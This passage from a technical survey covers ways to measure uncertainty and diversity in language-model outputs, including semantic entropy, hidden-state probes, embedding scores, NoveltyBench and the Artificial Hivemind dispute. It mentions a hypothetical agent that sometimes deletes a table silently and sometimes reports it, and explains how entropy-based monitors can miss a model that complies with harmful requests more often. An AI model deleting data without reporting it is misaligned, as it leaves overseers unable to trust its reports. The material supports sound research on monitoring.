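- The model's own probabilities set a minimum for each cluster. If "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, the cluster must have at least 0.9, even if each answer appeared only once. This makes the estimator useful even after a single answer.
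- The program keeps sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones.

Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needs only 59% as many samples as earlier estimators to detect wrong answers equally well. Across twelve combinations of three models and four datasets, its average AUROC with two answers per question was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the count-based version. With five answers, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76, so the method helps most when only a few answers can be sampled. These results measure the detection of wrong answers and do not directly show how close the estimates come to the true entropy.

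### Estimating the score from hidden states

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by predicting semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes such a vector as input.

To train the probe, the team recorded a hidden state for each question while the model gave one answer. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the count-based entropy and labelled the question as high or low entropy. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state, so training it did not require correct answers to the questions. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer from the model.

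The probes predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 across models and datasets. They did almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The team also gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, even though it had not been trained on such passages. This suggests that the probe had learned something about the model's uncertainty and was not just recognising difficult questions.

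These probes detected wrong answers on unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). They still did worse than sampling ten answers. They also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

### Agreement does not make an answer right

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address this kind of error, which can arise when a model learns a common misconception or when its training systematically produces dangerous behaviour. This is a serious limitation for forecasting whether other copies will repeat a mistake, because the mistakes that every run makes get the lowest score and are the most likely to be repeated by other copies in the same context.

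In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined questions for which all the sampled answers had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for every such question, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5.

Their proposed remedy uses the model's raw token scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score of the toy customer-support agent would leave its probabilities unchanged. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, indicates how well training covered a subject. They average the raw scores of the tokens in each answer, add up these averages within a cluster, divide by the number of answers sampled and reverse the sign.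 They call the result energy, and higher energy means more uncertainty.

| Model and dataset | All questions: entropy | All questions: energy | Unanimous answers: entropy | Unanimous answers: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, English trivia | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
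| ERNIE-21B, English trivia | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

The AUROC values improve consistently, but many unanimous errors still go undetected. Among unanimous answers, a wrong one gets a higher energy than a right one only about 60% to 67% of the time. Also, adding a constant to every score does not change the model's output, so the level of the scores is not guaranteed to mean the same thing in two different models. A threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

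Errors can also become consistent partway through a long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models of four sizes write long factual answers, checked the claims against the web, and computed semantic entropy for the unsupported ones. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run of unsupported claims. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims as initial ones (10,900 against 2,858).

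Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model treats its own false claim as part of the context, so its next tokens become more predictable even though they build on an error. An unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. The lower scores fit this explanation, but an average does not show how many false claims a detector with a given threshold would miss. The result also comes from a single preprint, which tested models with at most 8 billion parameters.

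Chakrabarti tested a remedy that uses a second, stronger model. At each step, the method compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the candidate tokens. Where the models diverge strongly, it makes the candidates with unusually large or small disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The method changes the model's output but doesn't fix the entropy score. It also needs the stronger model to run alongside the first, so it can't help with the strongest model available.

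### The same score for opposite behaviour

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so it can be the same for very different harm rates. Suppose ten copies of a model receive the same harmful request, and an analyst sorts their replies into refusals and compliances. The entropy is 0.47 bits whether one copy complies or nine do, but the harm rate is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

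Changing the entropy formula does not help distinguish the two cases. Vipulanandan and colleagues use a quadratic version, −log Σ p(c)², which is based on the agreement probability and equals 0.29 bits in both.

Entropy can fall as behaviour gets worse. If a model goes from complying half the time to complying nine times out of ten, its entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47. A monitor that raises an alarm only when entropy is high could miss the more dangerous model.

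Automatic clustering can also raise the entropy when replies comply in different ways. Nine refusals may all mean the same thing, but nine compliances could give nine different sets of instructions, none of which entails another. The entailment test would then put every reply in its own cluster, and one refusal with nine compliances would score 3.32 bits, instead of 0.47 with all the compliances in one cluster. The increase reflects the variety of the instructions and would be just as large if they were harmless. To get a harm rate from the same ten replies, the analyst has to label each cluster as harmful or harmless and add up the shares of the harmful ones.

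## Measuring distance between outputs with embeddings

Embeddings replace the yes-or-no decisions behind semantic entropy with degrees of similarity. An embedding is a vector, or long list of numbers, that represents a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar texts vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding thousands of answers takes little compute, and the method also works on long answers, which entailment tests handle poorly.

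Embedding similarity scores are hard to interpret. A score of 0.8 may mean that two answers share an idea, or only that they answer the same question. The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* is largely about this ambiguity.

### Three scores from one set of distances

Analysts usually compare two embeddings x and y by their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = Σ x(k) y(k) / (|x| × |y|)

The sum runs over the coordinates, and |x| is the length of x. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.2 here.

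The mean pairwise distance of n outputs is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(x(i), x(j))), for all i < j

*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) uses this formula to measure how much ten stories written for the same prompt differ.

Rao's quadratic entropy is the average distance between two outputs drawn at random when the same output can come up twice. If p(i) is the share of outputs in group i and d(i, j) is the distance between groups i and j, then

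Q = Σ Σ p(i) p(j) d(i, j)

If all groups are at distance 1 from each other, Q is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For the disk agent, this gives 0.70 when runs are grouped by meaning and 0.54 when they are grouped by consequence. If silent and reported deletions are instead only 0.1 apart, Q for the four meanings is 0.56. This is close to the value for grouping by consequence, but nobody has to decide that the two kinds of deletion are the same. With embeddings, each output normally counts as its own group with a share of 1/n, so Q equals D × (n − 1)/n.

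The Vendi score, which gives *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* its name, turns the similarities into an effective number. The analyst puts them in a table with n rows and n columns, in which every output has a similarity of 1 with itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ(i) of this matrix add up to 1, so they can take the place of the group shares in the entropy formula:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ(i) ln λ(i))

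If all n outputs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If every pair of outputs has zero similarity, all the eigenvalues are 1/n, and the score is n.

Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 give the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats, and its exponential is 1.38. The table shows this case and some others, assuming all pairs in a set are equally similar.

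| Outputs | Similarity of each pair | Mean pairwise distance | Rao's Q | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.5 |

The Vendi score rises from 1.38 to 3.5 as the set grows, although no pair becomes less similar. Unlike the mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and semantic entropy can only be compared between samples of the same size.

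Effective rank, a relative of the Vendi score, can give the opposite result to Rao's Q. It uses the same entropy of eigenvalues, but the analyst first subtracts the average embedding from every embedding. This removes what the outputs have in common, so the score measures how many directions the remaining differences take, regardless of their size. Two different outputs always have an effective rank of 1, because they differ along a single line.

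Schaeffer and colleagues used twelve topics for metaphors. Metaphors about time were the least diverse within models by Rao's Q (0.144) but the second most diverse by effective rank. Most answers stayed close to the river metaphor but differed from it slightly, in many different ways. Rao's Q is therefore better for measuring whether outputs are alike, and effective rank is better for measuring in how many ways they vary.

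### Opposite decisions can look like paraphrases

All of these scores are calculated only from the similarities between outputs, so any mistake the embedding model makes affects them too. The wording scores were higher for two paraphrased reports of a deletion than for "I will delete the table now" and its negation. If an embedding model gives both pairs a similarity of 0.8, each pair has a mean distance of 0.2, a Rao's Q of 0.10 and a Vendi score of 1.38, and no formula that uses only the similarities can distinguish the paraphrase from the negation.

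The opposite pair could even have a higher similarity score than the paraphrases. Its sentences share a topic, a format and every word except "not", and embedding similarity tends to rise with such overlap.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well similarity identifies answers that share an idea. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 100 answers to each of 15 prompts by main idea. The researchers then calculated how often a pair with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas. The median was 0.727, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarity is therefore some evidence that two answers share an idea, but it will often be misleading for a particular pair.

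In a 2021 experiment by Tevet and Berant, Sentence-BERT, a popular family of embedding models, gave the best automatic measure of varied content but did worse than human raters. Every measure based on neural networks did worse on a subset designed so that variety of wording didn't predict variety of content, so part of their apparent success came from wording. Garces Arias and colleagues found a similar link in stories, where scores for embedding distance, vocabulary and grammatical structure were so closely correlated that a single combined dimension explained 85.8% of the variance.

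Neither experiment tested opposite decisions, so anyone who wants to use embeddings on an agent's reports should first try them on some pairs of reports with opposite decisions.

### The evidence for a hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 requests that real users sent to chatbots and that allow many good answers. Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English requests and had GPT-4o pick out the open-ended ones. They also had three people check each request in a sample of 100, and a majority judged the request open-ended in 89% of cases.

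The main experiment used 100 of these requests. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, and OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small converted the answers into vectors. The team then averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers each model gave to the same request. Across the 25 models in the main analysis, this average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of combinations of model and request. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

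Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same line. For each request, the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 came from an average of about 8 of the 25 models.

Rewording the request made the answers only slightly less similar. In a further test with 42 models, the average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request.

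The team also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2. Even then, 81% of pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that developers need to restore diversity through training, because changes to sampling are not enough and put the burden on users.

More similar outputs are not necessarily worse. Among the Qwen2.5 models, average similarity exceeded 0.8 on 24% of requests for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and on 74% for the largest (72 billion). Some of the smallest model's variety may come from rambling or errors, which increase embedding distance just as new ideas do. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, and they acknowledge that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation.

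### How similar are answers with different ideas?

A null is the similarity expected if the effect were absent. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as the null for answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced this comparison and found a median similarity of about 0.11 for unrelated pairs, with only 0.05% of them above 0.8. They object that this null is far too easy to beat. One unrelated pair consists of an introduction to an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two competent answers to the same question will be more similar than that pair, whoever writes them.

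For their alternative null, they compare answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers share a topic, a language and roughly a length and style, so their similarity shows how much of the score comes from answering the same request. They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared privately, from 43 of the original models.

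The reanalysis identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, it clustered the embeddings and took pairs from different clusters. This is partly circular, because the same embeddings define the clusters and measure the similarity. For 15 requests, it used the ideas that Claude Fable 5 had assigned from the text alone.

| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
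|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas, min-p sampling (*Artificial Hivemind*) | – | 81% | 61.2% |

More than half of the pairs with different ideas have a similarity above 0.7, so passing that threshold is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Similarity above 0.8 is 1.9 times as common among the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* as among pairs from different clusters, and 3.1 times as common as among pairs with different labelled ideas.

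A rough calculation helps to interpret this gap. If 20% of pairs with different ideas and all pairs with the same idea exceed 0.8, about 52% of all pairs would have to share an idea for 61.2% to exceed the threshold. If 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed it, the figure is 43%. Some pairs with the same idea fall below 0.8, and accounting for them would raise these estimates. Accounting for a model's habits of style might lower them, because those habits can make answers similar even when their ideas differ. The percentages also come from different sets of answers, so the calculation only indicates that the remaining effect could be substantial.

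A shared style adds almost nothing to embedding similarity when the topics differ. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models wrote them. It is unknown whether style matters more when the answers are on the same topic.

The null also varies greatly between requests. With clusters, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. It was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 requests, so a score of 0.8 on those requests is no evidence of shared ideas. A threshold should therefore be set for each request, or at least for each type of request, instead of once for a whole benchmark.

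The number of models behind the 50 most similar answers should also be compared with a baseline. One model would supply all 50 if each model wrote only its own kind of answer, while 50 answers drawn at random from 25 indistinguishable models would come from about 22 of them. The observed count of 8 lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured the count for 25 models with truly different ideas.

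### Whether people would be more varied

We can't use either null to show that models are less creative than people, the concern behind the name "hivemind", because that requires human answers to the same requests. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so a group of people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three requests, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

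Garces Arias and colleagues compared how much stories vary when written by models and by people. They took 500 prompts from a Reddit creative writing forum, each with ten human-written stories, and calculated the mean pairwise distance between the stories for each prompt. These means averaged 0.645, with a standard deviation of 0.066. They then had four models write 100,000 stories for the same prompts under five sampling methods. No model reproduced the human pattern of variation well. The best combination of model and sampling method scored 0.434 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

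That score combines distance in meaning with variety of vocabulary and grammar, so it does not isolate variety of ideas. The researchers also favoured prompts whose human stories varied most in length, which may have raised the human baseline. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and are now old, so the study is more useful as an example of how to make the comparison than as evidence about current systems.

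The 0.645 figure can't serve as a human baseline for *Artificial Hivemind* either, because the two studies used different embedding models and different tasks. Each embedding model has its own scale. For the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the average similarity between metaphors from the same language model was 0.805 with OpenAI's embedding model and 0.831 with Google's EmbeddingGemma. With a threshold of 0.82, the average for the same texts would fall below the threshold with OpenAI's model and above it with Google's.

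### Clusters in a plot and clusters of ideas

The claim that time metaphors form two clusters is based on a plot. Embeddings have too many dimensions to draw, so Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and plotted the embeddings along the first two.

A plot of the first two directions can hide most of the differences between answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' new data, those two directions accounted for 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and it took 60 to 110 directions to account for 90%. For the answers from the 43 original models, the first two accounted for only 18% to 19%. Answers that overlap in the plot can therefore be far apart in the full space. Needing many directions does not prove that the ideas are diverse, because embeddings of ordinary text usually spread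 out this way.

Clustering in the full space avoids the plot but not the need for judgement. The three methods that found more than two clusters for every topic in the new data gave less uniform results for the original models' time metaphors:

| Clustering method | All 2,150 answers | Samples of 750 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, which fits overlapping groups | 42 or 44 | 16 to 18 |
| HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions | 5 | 2 to 3 |
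| Eigengap, which looks for weak links in a network | 4 | 1 to 3 |

Three deliberately coarse settings of the last two methods gave exactly two clusters for the full set. A reader could defend the original description by choosing one of those settings, or attack it by citing the mixture model. The counts mostly support Schaeffer and colleagues, but they can't establish how many ideas there are.

The content of the answers provides better evidence. Claude Fable 5 labelled the comparisons made by both the original and the newer models, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In the newer models' answers, a river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%. Weaving was not the second most common idea in either set.

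The labels appear reliable for this purpose. A separate instance of the model relabelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. For all 100 newer answers and 98 of the older ones, it agreed with the first labels about whether a river was present. However, both sets of labels came from the same model, and people labelled only 15 answers. The reanalysis also covers a different collection of models, 43 instead of the 25 behind the original plot.

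The reanalysis is much stronger evidence against the description of two clusters than against the hivemind. Newer models repeat themselves about as much as older ones on the original similarity measure. The excess of very similar pairs also remains under the stricter null, though it is much smaller than the original comparison implied.

### A higher score without more ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that only training can restore diversity. They reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways and sampled 50 answers from each model for every wording and topic. In the most effective wording, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The average effective rank within a model rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and the effective rank of all models' answers combined rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

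The number of ideas changed much less. When Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain request and 3.99 for the poet, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

More varied vocabulary and sentence structure could explain much of the rise in effective rank, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. But the count of ideas may also be too low. It included only ideas that appeared at least ten times in a sample of 100 answers, and the share of answers without a usable label rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Many rare new ideas would produce that rise, but so would vague answers. Prompting can therefore change an embedding score substantially, but the gain in ideas in this experiment is uncertain.

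### Checking the score on an agent

Suppose an analyst has the disk agent's ten final replies and wants to know whether two copies usually make the same decision. The right null is a pair of replies from the same context that report different decisions. Pairs of replies to unrelated tasks would be a poor null, because any two replies about the disk would look similar by comparison.

Labelling the ten runs by consequence gives 18 pairs that agree and 27 that don't. If the median similarity were 0.83 for the agreeing pairs and 0.81 for the others, the average over all pairs would probably exceed 0.8. The runs would then seem to agree strongly by a fixed threshold, even though most pairs disagree. Such a small gap between the medians would suggest that the score mostly reflects the shared subject of the replies.

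The analyst could instead choose a threshold that only 5% of disagreeing pairs exceed. With 27 such pairs, 5% is only one or two, so a reliable threshold needs many more labelled runs. The pairs are also not independent, since each run appears in nine of them. The analyst should set aside some labelled runs to test the threshold. They should then repeat the procedure with a second embedding model, calculating a new null and a new threshold for it. If the two models rank the same sets of runs differently, the ranking depends on the choice of embedding and is not safe to use.

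If the analyst also clusters the replies, reading a few from each cluster will show whether the clusters correspond to decisions. A cluster that mixes "I deleted the table" with "I left the table alone" doesn't separate decisions, even if it stands out clearly in a plot. When every run has a reliable label, the analyst can calculate the agreement probability directly, without embeddings. Embeddings are more useful when there are thousands of runs and people can label only a few hundred.

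## Judging whether two answers differ in substance

Two outputs are functionally equivalent if a user who has one gains little from the other. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, built a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) on this idea. This criterion is looser than the entailment test behind semantic entropy. Two stories with the same plot but different character names don't entail each other, but Zhang and colleagues count them as equivalent because a reader of the first would gain little from the second.

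### How NoveltyBench scores a model

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts to which a group of people would give many different answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices (roll a 20-sided die), facts with many correct answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing (a riddle) or opinions (the best car to get in 2023). The other 1,000 are real requests to ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out the requests that allow several good answers, and its classifications matched the researchers' on 85 of the 100 requests they checked.

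To sort the answers, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs as equivalent or different and trained a DeBERTa classifier on 1,000 of them. For the remaining 100 pairs, the main text gives an accuracy of 79% and an appendix gives 71%. The program builds classes in the same way as semantic clusters, except that it compares each new answer with a random member of every existing class instead of the first member. The first score is then

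distinct_k = number of classes among k answers

The second score, utility, also counts quality. It assumes that a user who has read an answer asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8, and that an answer equivalent to an earlier one is worth nothing:

utility_k = [(1 − p) / (1 − p^k)] × Σ p^(i−1) × new(i) × u(i)

Here new(i) is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 otherwise, and u(i) is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer).

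Suppose a model recommends a car four times. It names the Toyota RAV4 twice, then the Honda Civic, then the RAV4 again. The RAV4 answers have a quality of 8 and the Civic answer 7. The weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, which add up to 2.95, so the utility is (8 × 1 + 7 × 0.64) / 2.95 = 4.23.

| Answers in order | distinct_4 | utility_4 |
|---|---|---|
| RAV4 four times | 1 | 2.71 |
| RAV4, RAV4, Civic, RAV4 | 2 | 4.23 |
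| RAV4, Civic, RAV4, RAV4 | 2 | 4.61 |
| Four different cars, all with quality 8 | 4 | 8.00 |

The middle rows contain the same answers in a different order. The order of independent runs is arbitrary, so an analyst should average the utility over several shuffles.

### Results for older and newer models

Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025, at a temperature of 1. The table shows six of them.

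| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

A model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from its few alternatives. Larger models often gave fewer different answers than smaller ones in the same family. The smallest Llama gave the most, but its low utility means many were poor.

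Classifier errors can inflate these counts. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers 21% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would sort ten equivalent answers into about 2.1 classes on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was lower, so the classifier must make this error less often on near-identical answers. But a difference of a few tenths of a class between two models may still come from classifier errors.

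To compare models with people, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. When asked for the best car, they named eight different ones, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper name the RAV4 Hybrid. The group's answers were more varied than those of most models. Zhang and colleagues consider this a low estimate of human variety because all eight worked or studied at the same institution. However, the eight presumably knew what the benchmark measured, which may have encouraged unusual answers. The researchers also point out that one person asked the same question eight times would probably name the same car each time. The comparison is therefore most relevant to someone who would replace eight advisers with eight copies of a model.

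Three models roughly matched the human group when the researchers kept asking for a different answer in the same conversation. Rewording the prompt, or telling the model to give each user a novel answer, helped only slightly. Copies that run separately can't see each other's answers, so asking each one repeatedly would not make them differ from each other unless they shared a record of past answers.

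*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on newer models. It sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 open-ended requests and used a language model to sort each set of ten into equivalence classes. GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.67 classes, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 3.58 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 2.30. These figures do not belong in the table above because the requests and the sorting method differ from NoveltyBench's. But Llama 3.3 70B was tested on both, scoring 2.49 on NoveltyBench and 2.82 on MemBubble. The newer models fall on both sides of Llama's MemBubble score, which suggests that variety has not increased much. MemBubble's requests should favour variety, because it kept only those for which a test model's five trial answers included at least three kinds, with no kind appearing more than twice.

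Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the effect of memory, a store of information about the user from which an agent retrieves items. Each request concerned a subject on which the user had expressed a preference in a different situation. Across six models and five memory systems, memory reduced the number of classes by an average of 25% and the entropy by 34%. Putting the whole conversation history in the context instead made little difference on average. Copies that draw on the same memory are therefore likely to agree more often than copies without one. The study did not test whether different users' memories make copies' answers differ more.

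### What counts as different depends on the task

NoveltyBench uses one classifier for every kind of request. Jain and colleagues' taxonomy instead defines a meaningful difference separately for each of eight task types. To test whether one approach can work for every task, they had 22 people judge 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers. Half the group decided whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half applied the taxonomy's definition for that task. The majority votes of the two halves had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to adjust their standard to the task without being told to.

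The table shows how well automatic scores correlated with the votes of the group without the taxonomy. The middle column covers requests such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country."

| Score | All tasks | Several correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
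| Language models given the task's definition | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

The classifier did worst on requests with several correct answers. People found these easy to judge, since annotators agreed with each other 99% of the time. Each task type's column is based on only 15 pairs, so 0.13 is a rough estimate.

The results in the last row probably look better than they should. Jain and colleagues told these models the correct task type, but when models had to identify it themselves, commercial ones were right about 85% of the time and open ones about 50%. They also produced some of the pairs by asking GPT-4o to vary the exact feature the taxonomy specifies, which makes the difference easier to find for a model looking for that feature. The study included no mathematics problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them.

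Using the wrong notion of difference can also do harm when people try to increase variety. When asked in general terms for diverse answers, models gave an average of two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. The three commercial models gave a single answer when the instructions matched the task. On mathematics problems, the general requests did not produce different strategies, while the matched instructions produced two or three different strategies across five attempts.

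### Counting only outputs that work

Random text is extremely varied but useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measure effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs of acceptable quality:

effective semantic diversity = (different meanings among valid outputs) / (all outputs)

When the answers are programs, their meaning can be checked by running them. Researchers took 108 programming competition problems and removed the question from each, leaving only a description of the input, such as a list of sets of four numbers. A model could then write any function that accepts that input. They sampled 32 programs per task and ran them on a fixed set of test inputs. A program was valid if it returned a result for every input without an error, and two valid programs counted as having the same meaning if all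 their results matched.

Suppose four of ten programs crash, five return the sum of the numbers by various methods, and one returns the largest number. The six valid programs do two different things, so the score is 2/10 = 0.2. Changing the variable names or the kind of loop would not change the score. The tests may miss an input on which two programs differ, which would make the score too low.

Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise version, the share of pairs that differ. As printed, its formula counts a working program and a crashing one as different. If five of ten programs do the same thing and the other five crash, 25 of the 45 pairs differ and the score is 0.56, although there is only one distinct behavior among the working programs. The pairwise score can therefore rise because the number of working programs has changed.

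The researchers compared Llama models after supervised fine-tuning with versions that had also gone through preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers that people or a reward model rate highly. They report each change as an effect size, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread, and treat values beyond 0.8 as large. For programs, preference tuning reduced variety of wording (−0.83) and of code structure (−1.30) but increased effective semantic diversity (+0.77), which reflects the supply of different working programs. Measuring wording alone would have shown a loss of variety and missed this increase.

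Preference tuning produced this increase mostly by making more programs work. Among the valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more repetition than the fine-tuned ones. The overall increase matters when collecting usable programs, but only the valid programs are relevant to whether two working copies will do the same thing.

Results differed for creative writing, where GPT-4.1 mini rated quality and similarity. Preference tuning increased variety of wording (+1.48) and effective semantic diversity (+1.54), but reduced variety of content when quality was ignored (−2.39). The effect of preference tuning on wording therefore depends on the task.

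### Different solutions that use the same approach

All correct solutions to a mathematics problem share the same final answer, so checking that answer can't reveal variety among them. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead compare approaches, counting two solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in the viewpoint they take.

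Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, with two people judging each pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. The researchers had aimed for about half the pairs to share an approach, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, where people evidently found the definition harder to apply.

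Common scores often contradicted these labels. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their approaches differ, because they restate the same conditions and use the same notation. Light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as further apart than two with different approaches, whether the score used word pairs or embeddings.

To test more scores, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge, a language model that labels outputs according to written instructions. The judge matched the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. They had the judge group solutions to 469 problems by approach, where each problem allows at least three approaches. From these groups they drew sets of four solutions and checked how often each score ranked the set with more approaches higher. In the table, each letter stands for one approach.

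| Tier | Less varied set | More varied set | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAAA | AABB | 0 against 4 of 6 |
| 2 | AABB | AABC | 4 against 5 of 6 |
| 3 | AABC | ABCD | 5 against 6 of 6 |

Five scores, including Self-BLEU, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations, did well in tier 1 but much worse in tiers 2 and 3. The same happened on a harder set of olympiad problems. These scores can therefore distinguish one approach from two, but not reliably two from three.

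Averaging over pairs explains part of this. Even a perfect pairwise score would rise by 0.67 in tier 1 but only 0.17 in each of the other tiers, so small errors matter more in those tiers. Lee and colleagues blame the distance scores themselves, because they also misjudged individual pairs. But the scores did about as well on individual pairs as in tier 1, so both explanations probably contribute.

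The researchers then examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when its final answer is correct. DIVER, a variant of this training, also rewards solutions that differ from the model's other solutions in wording or equations. The table gives averages over three training runs of Qwen2.5 3B.

| Reward | Solved in one attempt (%) | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
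|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.2 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 28.4 | 1.71 |
| Correct answers and varied wording | 28.8 | 1.61 |
| Correct answers and varied equations | 29.3 | 1.75 |

DIVER, which rewards variety in wording or equations, preserved that variety, but the number of approaches the model used fell about as much as it did without the reward. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, 80.6% of the increase in varied wording arose because solutions with the same approach came to differ more from each other.

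### When a program identifies the solution

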